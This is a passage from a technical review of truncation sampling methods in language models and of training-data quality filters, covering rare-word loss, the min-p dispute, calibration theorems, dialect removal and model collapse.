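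Each model received the 256 tokens before the word and then the word itself, one token at a time. If the sampling rule would have removed any of the word's tokens, the word counted as unreachable in that context. The Word Coverage Score is the share of contexts in which the word was reachable. The table gives results for default or recommended settings, or the nearest ones tested. Several of these settings combine two cutoffs with a temperature.

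| Model | Settings | Words unreachable in all ten contexts | Contexts where the word was reachable, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B (base) | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1.0 | 22% | 173 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | p = 0.9, T = 0.7 | 31% | 230 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | p = 0.95, T = 0.7 | 37% | 160 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 43% | 144 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 48% | 124 |
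| Gemma-4-E4B-it (instruction-tuned) | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1.0 | 57% | 59 |

Even the best of these models could have used the author's word in fewer than a quarter of the contexts. The two Gemma-4 rows have the same settings and token vocabulary, so the difference between them must come from training. Fine-tuning had a much smaller effect on average, lowering the score from 0.290 to 0.277 across all pairs and settings tested, though it made more words reachable with Gemma-3-12B.

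A word that is unreachable in ten contexts may still be reachable in others, especially if the user has just mentioned it, so Awad and colleagues overstate their result when they call such words "erased". The contexts come from books published before 1919, and a modern model may assign low probability to their phrasing for reasons unrelated to the target word. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for leading systems.

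The score also depends on how a model splits words into pieces. A word split into three pieces has to pass the cutoff three times instead of once, which makes comparisons between model families unreliable. Because the score counts a word as either reachable or not, it doesn't capture words that survive the cutoff but become much less probable. Awad and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on the loss.

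### What the lost words are worth

Neither study shows that restoring the excluded words would improve the writing. The tail contains both suitable words and errors, so a looser cutoff lets in both. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated text with probability floors but did not have anyone rate its quality.

The best evidence on quality comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who showed readers the opening of a document and two possible endings, both generated by GPT-2 Large, and asked which was more likely to belong to the same document. Readers chose the ending written with eta sampling 53% of the time and the one written with top-p 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The methods scored about the same on an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text.

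Eta sampling was also better at escaping repetition than top-p, which often left only the repeated word available. The researchers took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last few tokens of each one five times. GPT-2 Large continued the repetition in 47% of its completions with top-p and in 26% with eta sampling.

These results favour eta sampling for long, open-ended writing by an old model. But in one example from the same paper, where the prompt listed countries with their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct next capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed other words. A strict cutoff may suit factual answers better.

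Quality ratings of typical texts can also miss losses that are concentrated in a few topics or groups. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation could remove a model's ability to discuss already rare names and topics. They also ask which kinds of language, perhaps including dialects, truncation excludes without anyone noticing.

### Easier to detect, but not necessarily worse

Truncation makes machine text more predictable than human text, and software can detect the difference. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated about 1.9 million texts with six open models and trained simple classifiers to separate them from human writing, using only the average log-probability of the tokens and the variety of short word sequences. On average, the classifiers rated a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text about 97% of the time.

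Looser cutoffs made detection harder, and this figure fell from 97.8% to 93.5% as p rose from 0.6 to 0.95. Text from Qwen2-7B was also much harder to detect when the researchers used probability floors instead of top-p 0.9, especially with the floors that excluded the fewest human words. With GPT2-XL, some floors made detection easier and others made it harder, so excluding human words can only partly explain why text is detectable.

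Text that is easy to detect as machine-written can still be good. When people rated 300 texts, their quality ratings had almost no correlation with how machine-like the classifier judged the texts to be. Random gibberish can be hard for such a classifier to detect because it is varied and unpredictable.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular because of claims that it improves both quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting m between 0.05 and 0.1, and the gains they report are largest at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p.

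At a temperature of 0.7, however, the scores were 35.2% for min-p and 36.1% for top-p. Min-p's advantage came at a setting that halved the model's accuracy even with min-p. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3 and top-p only 0.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about as well as min-p did, and min-p seems to have kept the answers readable but not accurate.

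The paper also reported that human readers preferred stories written with min-p. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found that the paper's original version had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without truncation, which had done well. At a temperature of 1 and the more permissive settings, readers rated the quality of the stories 7.96 out of 10 for plain sampling, 8.02 for min-p and 7.67 for top-p.

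Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests on these data, comparing min-p with each alternative on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the usual 5% level. When many tests are run, a few can be significant by chance, and after a standard correction for this, only one result remained significant.

The correction is strict, and five successes out of twelve are more than luck would usually produce. The data therefore don't show that min-p is no better, but they undermine the original claim that it "consistently" scored higher. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that every participant rated the same three stories for each setting, so a difference may reflect those stories more than the method.

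The critics also disputed the benchmark results, arguing that a method looks better if researchers try more settings for it. They reran GSM8K with nine model families or sizes, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule, and compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Min-p did no better than the other methods. After a correction to the prompt format, it did better than them for two of twelve models.

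Nguyen and colleagues have since added the missing scores and withdrawn a claim, based on a search that returned many false matches, that 54,000 software projects used min-p. They also ran a second study with human readers, which they say reinforced their findings. But Schaeffer and colleagues found in the same data that min-p was ahead only where every method scored worse than at lower temperatures.

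The critics have the stronger case for ordinary use. They tentatively conclude that all the methods perform about equally well after equal tuning, but stress that new evidence could change this. Min-p does appear to limit the damage from a high temperature for people who want one for some other reason.

Awad and colleagues found that, for most models, min-p made more of the rare human words they tested reachable than top-p did, over the range of settings they tried.

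### Newer rules

Several later methods try to set the cutoff without a fixed number. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) use the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ P(v)², as the threshold, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. They report that accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tasks falls much less at high temperatures than with other rules, and that readers preferred the resulting stories.

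The rule can be very strict. For the invented distribution above, the threshold is 0.27, so the rule keeps only the token with probability 0.42, which gives the same result as greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, it keeps three tokens. The paper also includes a looser variant for users who want more variety.

Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, applies the cutoff to a model's scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The method keeps tokens whose scores are within a set distance of the highest, widens that distance when entropy is high, and can turn truncation off. Dia used it to generate practice answers while training a reasoning model. Compared with no truncation, it raised average benchmark scores by 1.9 percentage points when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens and by 5.2 points when the limit was 32,000. The larger gain at the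 higher limit fits the idea that the risk from bad tokens builds up over a long text.

Competitive programming was the exception. At the 8,000-token limit, the model's contest rating was 59 points lower with truncation than without it, but at the longer limits it was more than 200 points higher with truncation. Dia suggests that truncation made it harder for the model to write a complete and correct program under a tight limit.

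Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, adjust the probabilities before any cutoff applies. Their method makes common function words less likely and words especially suited to the context more likely. They report gains in diversity, coherence and, especially at high temperatures, reasoning accuracy. In principle, this could lift a rare but fitting word above the threshold without letting in the unsuitable tokens ranked near it.

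## Whether any cutoff can separate rare valid text from errors

Except for locally typical sampling, the truncation rules in the previous section all sort tokens by probability and remove those below a cutoff. They differ mainly in where they place the cutoff. If every valid token ranked above every invalid one, a well-placed cutoff could remove all the invalid tokens without losing any valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested language models and found that they often do not rank tokens this well.

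### Order calibration and shape calibration

A cutoff at a single step has a precision and a recall, like the threshold in the earlier example with 60 valid answers. Here precision is measured over tokens and recall over whole texts, so removing a token that begins many valid texts lowers recall more than removing one that begins a single text.

Suppose a model ranks six candidate tokens. The third and fifth are invalid, and the other four each begin the same number of valid texts.

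| Tokens kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% |

No likelihood cutoff keeps every valid token and removes every invalid one. A cutoff would do this if the model were order calibrated, meaning that every valid token has at least as much probability as every invalid one.

Shape calibration is a stricter standard. It requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid texts that begin with it. A shape-calibrated model asked for a random US state would start with "New" 8% of the time, because four of the fifty states do, and with "Ohio" 2% of the time. A model can rank every state above everything else and still fail this standard, for example by naming the same state nine times out of ten.

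For complete texts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues define validity as the total probability of all valid texts. Diversity measures how evenly the model spreads that probability:

diversity = e^H / (number of valid texts)

H is the entropy of the distribution over valid texts alone. A model that names all fifty states equally often has a diversity of 1, and one that alternates between two states has a diversity of 2/50, or 0.04. The definition treats all valid texts as equally desirable, so fifty rewordings of one joke count as much as fifty different jokes.

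### Labelling the tail

The researchers labelled tokens with the method used for the Eco-Station story. A completed text passed only if the judge model gave it at least nine out of ten for grammar, meaning and overall quality. Replacing the greedy completion with ten random ones hardly changed the results.

They first did this for a single step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, computing precision and recall for cutoffs down to rank 80,000. Precision dropped sharply within the top ranks, while recall rose slowly across the whole range. In one example, the token "cartoons", ranked 42,273rd after "In", led to a story that scored ten.

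One experiment used trees of continuations three tokens deep, with prompts that asked for stories, jokes, poems and similar texts. Each step included every tenth token from the 1,000 most likely, so each tree had a million branches. A token counted as valid if at least one text containing it was valid.

They then looked for the best possible cutoffs, allowing a different one at every branch. Even these had to exclude valid tokens or admit invalid ones, and the trade-off got worse from the first token to the second and from the second to the third. Because the cutoff could vary by branch, the results apply to any rule that keeps the top of the ranking, however it picks the cutoff. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), for example, sets its cutoff from the pattern of the sorted scores and is unaffected by temperature, but it still keeps only the top of the same ranking.

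The study covers 14 models and compares sizes within the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Larger models had a slightly better trade-off between precision and recall overall, but recall at 80% precision stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. Each result averages only three prompts and positions, so differences between neighbouring sizes may be noise.

The judge's mistakes could produce part of this pattern, since it agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time. Suppose a model ranks 100 valid tokens above 900 invalid ones, and a judge mislabels 19% of all the tokens at random. The judge will call 81 of the top 100 valid, along with 171 of the other 900. A cutoff after the first 100 will then appear to have a precision of 81% and a recall of 32%, although it separates the tokens perfectly.

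The precision and recall figures are therefore less trustworthy than the examples, which readers can check for themselves. "Ineeded" is an error and the Eco-Station story is valid, yet the model ranked "Ineeded" nearly 10,000 places above the story.

Human writing provides some evidence that does not depend on a judge. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran their test on a Wikinews report about events in January 2026, after all their models had finished training. Top-k sampling with k = 10 would have excluded 25% of the report's tokens with GPT2-XL and 15% with Qwen2-7B. Suitable words therefore often rank low, but a published article contains no rejected alternatives, so it cannot show how many errors rank above those words.

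### What a perfect filter would add

To estimate how much the bad ordering reduces diversity, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an "oracle" filter that keeps only the tokens labelled valid. They applied it to the first two tokens of each text and then let the model continue normally. For the ordinary methods, they tried a range of temperatures and cutoffs and took the most diverse result with a validity of at least 80%.

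| Method | Difference in meaning (higher is more diverse) | Overlap in wording (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filtering | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle leads top-k by only 0.07 in the middle column, less than the reported spread of each score (0.11 to 0.15), and the two methods barely differ in wording. The oracle also drew evenly from the valid tokens, whereas the other methods drew in proportion to the model's probabilities, so part of its lead may come from a better-shaped distribution rather than a better ordering of tokens. But the oracle controlled only two tokens per text, and filtering every token might help much more.

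The choice of cutoff rule also matters. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) compared rules after tuning them to the same average risk. With GPT2-XL at the strictest risk level, top-p had the lowest recall, 0.17, while the best rule had 0.25. At the loosest level, the best rule reached 0.41.

### How small losses compound

Suppose a text can continue in several valid ways at each of ten points, and a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each. Then 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the valid texts remain reachable. With fifty such points, about 0.001% do.

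The 80% rates can be multiplied exactly because each applies only to the valid texts that survived all the earlier steps. This differs from the average exclusion rates in the previous section, which should not be multiplied because exclusions can cluster in the same sentences.

A decoder might use looser cutoffs to avoid these losses, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this can help at only a few steps if most of the output has to be valid. Their theorem concerns hard steps, where any cutoff with high precision loses at least a certain share of the valid texts. Suppose that at each of ten hard steps, any cutoff with a precision of at least 95% loses at least 20% of the remaining valid texts, and that a user wants 80% of outputs to be valid. Precision can then fall below 95% at no more than four of the steps, because five such steps would leave fewer than 78% of outputs valid. The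 other six steps together keep at most about 26% of the valid texts.

Precision multiplies across steps too. Five steps with precision below 95% would bring overall precision under 78%, so at most four of the ten can have loose cutoffs. Each of the other six excludes at least 20% of the remaining valid texts, so at most 0.8^6, or 26%, stay reachable. With fifty hard steps, the limit is about 0.003%.

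The theorem assumes that many steps are hard, and nobody has counted them in real text. The searches went only three tokens deep. The number of hard steps may range from zero in a factual answer to hundreds in a story.

The theorem also assumes that the decoder is equally likely to pick any token it keeps, but real decoders are not. Suppose a cutoff keeps 50 valid tokens with 99% of the probability and 50 invalid ones with 1%. Its precision is 50% under the theorem, but a decoder that follows the model's probabilities will pick an invalid token only 1% of the time. Real systems can therefore use looser cutoffs than the theorem suggests, which keeps rare valid tokens available, although the decoder will seldom pick them.

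### When the order is right and the shape is wrong

Raising the temperature is the usual way to draw rare valid tokens more often, but it makes improbable tokens more likely whether or not they are valid. Suppose only the two most likely tokens are valid, and each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it. The first has a probability of 90%, the second 9%, and all the invalid tokens together 1%. If a higher temperature makes each token half as likely as the one above it, the first two have 50% and 25%, and the invalid tokens together have 25%.

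A second theorem by Banayeeanzade and colleagues extends this example to whole texts. It assumes that valid tokens hold all the top ranks and that probability falls by a constant ratio from each rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the upper limit on diversity from adjusting temperature alone approaches one half per branching step, or about 0.1% after ten steps. In the distributions the researchers measured, the constant ratio fits the top of the ranking, but probability falls more slowly in the tail.

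The researchers also used two tasks, naming a random US state and generating a short sequence of random digits. The valid answers to both are known exactly, so no judge was needed. Every digit sequence should be equally likely, but a few three-digit sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. The trade-off between validity and diversity worsened as the sequences grew from two digits to four.

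One rule tested against the standard cutoffs is given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. On the state task, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this rule achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and once only those remain, a high temperature can even out their probabilities without the risk of choosing an invalid token. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because they kept too many or too few tokens.

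The same rule was often nearly perfect on unrestricted random digits across four model families. It fell short when the digits' sum also had to meet a condition, because the models ranked some invalid digits above some valid ones.

A cutoff in the right place can work well for a short list of familiar items. The evidence against cutoffs is stronger for open-ended writing and for tasks with conditions the model handles poorly. In a single programming task, correct and incorrect programs were mixed throughout the probability ranking.

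### The theoretical case for thresholds

Hewitt and colleagues call truncation "desmoothing" because in their mixture account it removes nearly uniform noise. If the noise were exactly uniform, every word with some true probability would rank above every word with none, and one cutoff could separate them perfectly. The ordering errors above suggest that models also make other kinds of mistakes.

The noise account also implies a very low threshold. If noise makes up 20% of the distribution and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, each word receives about 0.000004 from noise. Any word well above that level must have some true probability. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a floor of 0.0009 for eta sampling, which is more than 200 times higher, so under their noise account it removes many real continuations.

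They accept this loss because a bad word can do much more damage than a missing good one. They illustrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of five-word phrases. When they mixed in uniform noise, the model began a passage about a medical disorder and then collapsed into strings such as "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". One word from outside the counted phrases creates a context that is missing from the model's counts, and everything after it is little better than random.

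*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) scores a cutoff by a weighted sum of two errors. The first is the true probability of the words it removes, and the second is the probability it leaves on words that should have none. Eta sampling is close to optimal when the second error has much more weight. That weighting suits an encyclopedia article better than a brainstorming session. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) found the same tradeoff in practice: truncation and similar methods raised precision but lowered recall.

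Finlayson and colleagues prove a guarantee for thresholds that does not assume uniform noise. Suppose a model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. It can then misplace at most 5% of the total, so any token it gives more than 5% must have a true probability above zero. In general, if the model never underestimates a token by more than a factor of e^δ, a threshold of 1 − e^(−δ) removes every token whose true probability is zero. This guarantee would justify a threshold of 0.0003 only if the model gave every token at least 99.97% of its true probability.

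These guarantees concern what people write, which isn't always valid. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using internet text as a stand-in for the true distribution, but internet text contains many missing spaces, so an error like "Ineeded" can have a nonzero probability under that distribution.

*Decoding Game* (Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2024) models text generation as a contest. One player chooses how to sample, and an opponent then picks the true distribution that is worst for that player, within a fixed distance of the model's. For a single token, cutting off the tail and rescaling the rest is approximately the best strategy. However, the first player's score is the average log-probability of the output under the true distribution, so a rare word scores badly however apt it is. The result supports truncation for people who want typical text.

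In *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025) offer a related defence. They derive top-k sampling from the assumption that only a few next tokens have a true probability above zero. That is plausible after "My name", but not after "The", which many different words can follow.

### A rule that can drop the more probable token

No threshold can keep a valid token while removing an invalid one ranked above it. Finlayson and colleagues found a method that can do this for errors caused by the softmax bottleneck, which limits the distributions a model can produce. A model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, around a thousand for the GPT-2 family. It computes the score of each of some 50,000 tokens as a weighted sum of those numbers, so it cannot set all the scores independently. Raising one token's score also changes the scores of tokens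 with similar weights.

The weights are known, so they can be used to work out which errors the bottleneck could have caused. In a model trained as well as possible, the weights have the same average under the model's probabilities as under the true probabilities. The proposed rule, basis-aware threshold sampling, keeps a token only if this equality cannot hold if the token's true probability is zero.

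The paper gives an example with three tokens and a summary of only one number:

| Token | Weight | Model's probability | Highest true probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column assumes that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. The average weight under the model's probabilities is about 0.585. The rule then checks each token in turn:

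- If A were impossible, true probabilities of 0.70 for B and 0.30 for C would give the right average and stay within the limits. A may be an error, so the rule rejects it.
- If B were impossible, the average could not exceed 0.55, the larger of the two remaining weights. B must be real.
- If C were impossible, A would need a probability of about 0.78 to bring the average down to 0.585, which is above its limit. C must be real.

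The rule keeps C and rejects A, although A is almost twice as probable. An ordinary threshold based on the same factor of 1.9 would be 0.47 and would keep only B.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the rule on four sizes of GPT-2. At strict settings, combining it with eta sampling raised an automatic score for similarity to human text by about two or three points out of 100 at every size. When each method used its best setting, none consistently scored highest. Human readers narrowly preferred the combined method, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another.

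The rule is also slow. A full check of one token took more than a minute, and an approximation with about 20 constraints took about a second. Since very probable tokens need no check, the average was roughly 0.1 seconds per token.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a continuing limit on standard models. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the bottleneck in theory leaves greedy decoding unaffected, because any token can still be the most probable one. It therefore damages the rest of the distribution, which matters most for rare text. But Chen and colleagues point out that the bottleneck is only one source of error, and the rule cannot correct a model that never learned that a word was suitable.

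### Adding a signal of risk

Other decoders predict when an unusual choice would cause an error. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. In one problem about sports equipment, the model had to write the price of a pair of cleats. Its most probable token, "20", led to the right total, while "30" led to a wrong one. A high temperature can make the answer wrong at that point, though it does little harm in the surrounding prose.

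Selective sampling uses a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, the risk that sampling the next token will lead to a wrong answer. It takes the most probable token where the predicted risk is high and samples normally elsewhere. The classifier is trained on risks measured by trying several next tokens at each position and checking how often the finished answer is wrong.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selective sampling gave the best balance of accuracy and diversity across temperatures on all three sets of problems. Its summary scores were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p. Most of the gain came at higher temperatures. The classifier works only for the model it was trained on, but a classifier trained on one set of problems also helped on another.

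*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses factual errors in open-ended text without using labelled answers. A model may be uncertain at the start of a sentence because many openings are fine, or uncertain about a screenwriter's name because it has not learned it. The two probability distributions can look alike, so the method distinguishes these cases by comparing models of different sizes from one family. If uncertainty shrinks as the models grow, it probably reflects missing knowledge.

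A small additional model estimates how much uncertainty would remain in an infinitely large model. The excess R, the current model's entropy minus this estimate, sets the cutoff for nucleus sampling:

p = e^(−R/T)

The setting T controls how cautious the method is. With T = 1, an excess of 0.1 gives a p of 0.90, and an excess of 1 gives 0.37. In tests with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method produced more factual text than top-p at the same diversity. Human raters preferred its output overall in 29.5% of comparisons and top-p's in 17%, and the rest were ties. On factuality alone, the lead was smaller, at 26% to 20.5%, and not statistically significant. Generation took about 11% longer.

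Both methods adjust how strict sampling is at each position, but neither changes the order of the tokens. Selective sampling ran on top of min-p in these tests, so it could not restore anything that min-p removed. Chang and colleagues prove that their cutoff can exclude every false token, but only if the top-ranked tokens are the factual ones, which is the same condition as order calibration. Such methods can help where the cutoff is in the wrong place, as in the state task, but they cannot keep a good word ranked below a bad one without also keeping the bad one.

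Separating rare valid text from errors requires a signal about each token. The labelling method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues provides one, but checking 1,000 candidates at every step of a 100-token text would take 100,000 completions, each assessed by a judge that is wrong about one time in five.

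## Perplexity and quality filters on training text

A decoder can only use the probabilities a model has learned, which depend on the text its developers chose for training. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers use perplexity filters, among other automatic methods, to remove menus, spam and lists of search terms from it.

### Scoring web pages against Wikipedia

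Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, built a pipeline that sorts web pages by perplexity. They ran it on one month's crawl of about three billion pages:

1. Remove repeated paragraphs, which make up about 70% of the text.
2. Identify the language of each page, and discard pages whose language is unclear.
3. For each of 48 languages, train a small model on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the four before it, and compute the perplexity of the web text under that model.
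4. Split the pages in each language into three equal bands by perplexity, called head, middle and tail.

Perplexity measures how unlike Wikipedia a page is. Wenzek and colleagues found it a fairly good guide to quality, as journalism had low perplexity and keyword lists had high perplexity. But the high-perplexity band also contained valid text, such as conversational blog comments and forum posts full of specialist jargon, so they kept all three bands and let users choose which to use. *CCMatrix* (2019), which used the same pipeline to look for translated sentences, kept only pages with low perplexity.

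Some developers still use a fixed cutoff. *LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal work, scored its training text with a small Qwen model and dropped everything with a perplexity above 30. A few unusual words can push a passage over such a cutoff. If a 100-token passage had a perplexity of 20, replacing ten tokens with spellings or word forms that the model finds 100 times less probable would raise it to 20 × 100^(10/100), or about 32, and the filter would drop the passage.

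### Classifiers and blocklists

Developers also filter training text with quality classifiers and blocklists, neither of which uses the text's probability. They train a classifier to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. A blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word. Like perplexity filters, both methods treat one kind of text as the standard.

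In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used the published description to rebuild the quality classifier that filtered training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They trained it to separate books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from a random sample of Common Crawl, then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

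Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas had higher average quality scores. Each factor had a small effect in a regression on 968 schools. For example, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees was associated with a rise of one point in the average score. Together, the factors predict a gap of about 12 points between schools in an entirely rural area where 20% of adults have degrees and those in an entirely urban one where 70% do and homes cost four times as much. But these and the other school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

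Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. The classifier gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. It was measuring a style that is a poor indicator of accuracy or literary merit.

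In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the blocklist used to filter C4, a widely used corpus from a 2019 web crawl. The list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers used a classifier to estimate each document's dialect, and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed documents about medicine, science and law, and in a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content.

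### How little African American English remains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted AAE, which they call African American Language, in 12 open corpora. The table gives some of their results. The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAE, per million |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 1,800 |
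| Dolma | 1,200 |
| C4 without its blocklist | 1,100 |
| C4 | 700 |
| FineWeb | 300 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 100 |
| RedPajama | 70 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational text only) | 9 |

The blocklist explains only a small part of the shortage in C4, since even without it the share would be about 0.1%.

These counts are rough because the classifier was trained on tweets and often labels other text as AAE. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50 to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier may also have missed real AAE, which this check could not detect.

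The annotators judged 51% of the AAE texts they found in C4 unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human at all. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. About 12% of the documents classified as AAE shared sequences of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people speak. The annotators also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones.

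Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text in AAE and in White Mainstream English, their term for the standard variety. Thirteen gave AAE lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, so a filter with a formal reference collection does not always penalise dialect. The study compared average scores, but the number of documents a filter removes also depends on its cutoff.

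Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural AAE conversation than tweets or lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent corpora rely heavily on learned quality scores, and some have replaced the single cutoff with a sliding scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such a corpus for an open model. The developers first used simple rules to cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. One classifier sorted these documents into 24 topics, and another ranked those within each topic by quality. In one example of the scale, the developers discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times.

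Ranking pages within each topic prevents a topic from disappearing just because its pages are less polished than those on other topics, but it doesn't protect dialects, because pages in a dialect are ranked against standard English pages on the same topic. The standard for quality has also shifted from encyclopedias towards helpful answers, as the classifier's examples of good text include chatbot conversations and simple explanations from an online forum. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twenty quality tiers.

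Other developers filter more strictly. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) starts from a version of FineWeb-Edu and keeps only the 16% of documents that score above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. *CORTEX* (2026) uses scores from leading language models for several qualities, including reasoning and expression. Some developers still use blocklists, for example in *AICC* (2025).

Quality classifiers can also introduce likelihood filtering indirectly. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removes only text with extremely low perplexity, about 2% of the total, but it includes high-perplexity text among the bad examples for its quality classifier. The classifier can therefore learn to reject improbable text without computing the text's probability.

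### From missing to improbable

The C4 blocklist shows roughly how much a filter can lower a dialect's probability. It kept 58% of documents in African American English (AAE) and 93.8% of those in White-aligned English, which cut the odds of AAE relative to White-aligned English by 38%. If a model matched the corpus exactly, its odds of starting a document in AAE rather than White-aligned English would fall by the same amount.

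This loss mainly affects the start of a text, because a model trained on enough AAE can adjust its predictions to the dialect after a few sentences. The greater danger is that the training data contains too little AAE for the model to learn its patterns. The model then gives AAE word forms too little probability even in the middle of an AAE passage, which makes nucleus sampling more likely to exclude them.

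Some evidence fits this account. Deas and colleagues estimate that about 0.02% of documents in the main training mix for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, are in AAE. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter base model rarely continued AAE text with AAE features, at a rate of 0.022, and almost never did so after instruction training. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, connect the scarcity of dialect in training text with later stages, including reward models that score AAE lower. But none of the three filter audits described above compared models trained with and without the removed text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

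### Training on model output

The web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and developers also generate text to train models on. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in work showing that models degrade if each generation trains only on the output of the one before.

Rare text is especially likely to disappear when models are trained on other models' output. Suppose one page in a thousand is in a certain dialect, and a model that has learned this share perfectly generates 1,000 pages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them is in the dialect. If none is, the successor has no examples of the dialect to learn from, and later generations cannot recover it. Truncation makes this worse because any word that a cutoff excludes is also missing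 from the new training text.

Keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents the collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) studied a series of simple linear models. Errors kept growing when each generation's data replaced the last, but when all the data accumulated, the error never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error from training on the original data alone. *Model non-collapse* (2025) similarly found that, when estimating the probabilities of separate items such as words, collapse is avoidable if every batch has a steady chance of including real samples.

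*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, argues that mixing in real data solves the problem only if the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions in use, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of real tail data. An error 1.64 times as large counts as collapse under the first definition, but a critic who worries about runaway degradation may find it acceptable. The experiments also differ, because *Strong Model Collapse* compares training sets of a fixed size, where each synthetic example replaces a real one.

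The limit on average error does not protect rare dialects, because a dialect can disappear while the average stays low. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities may suffer first. Keeping the original data also protects only the text that passed the original filters.

### Perplexity filters on users' prompts

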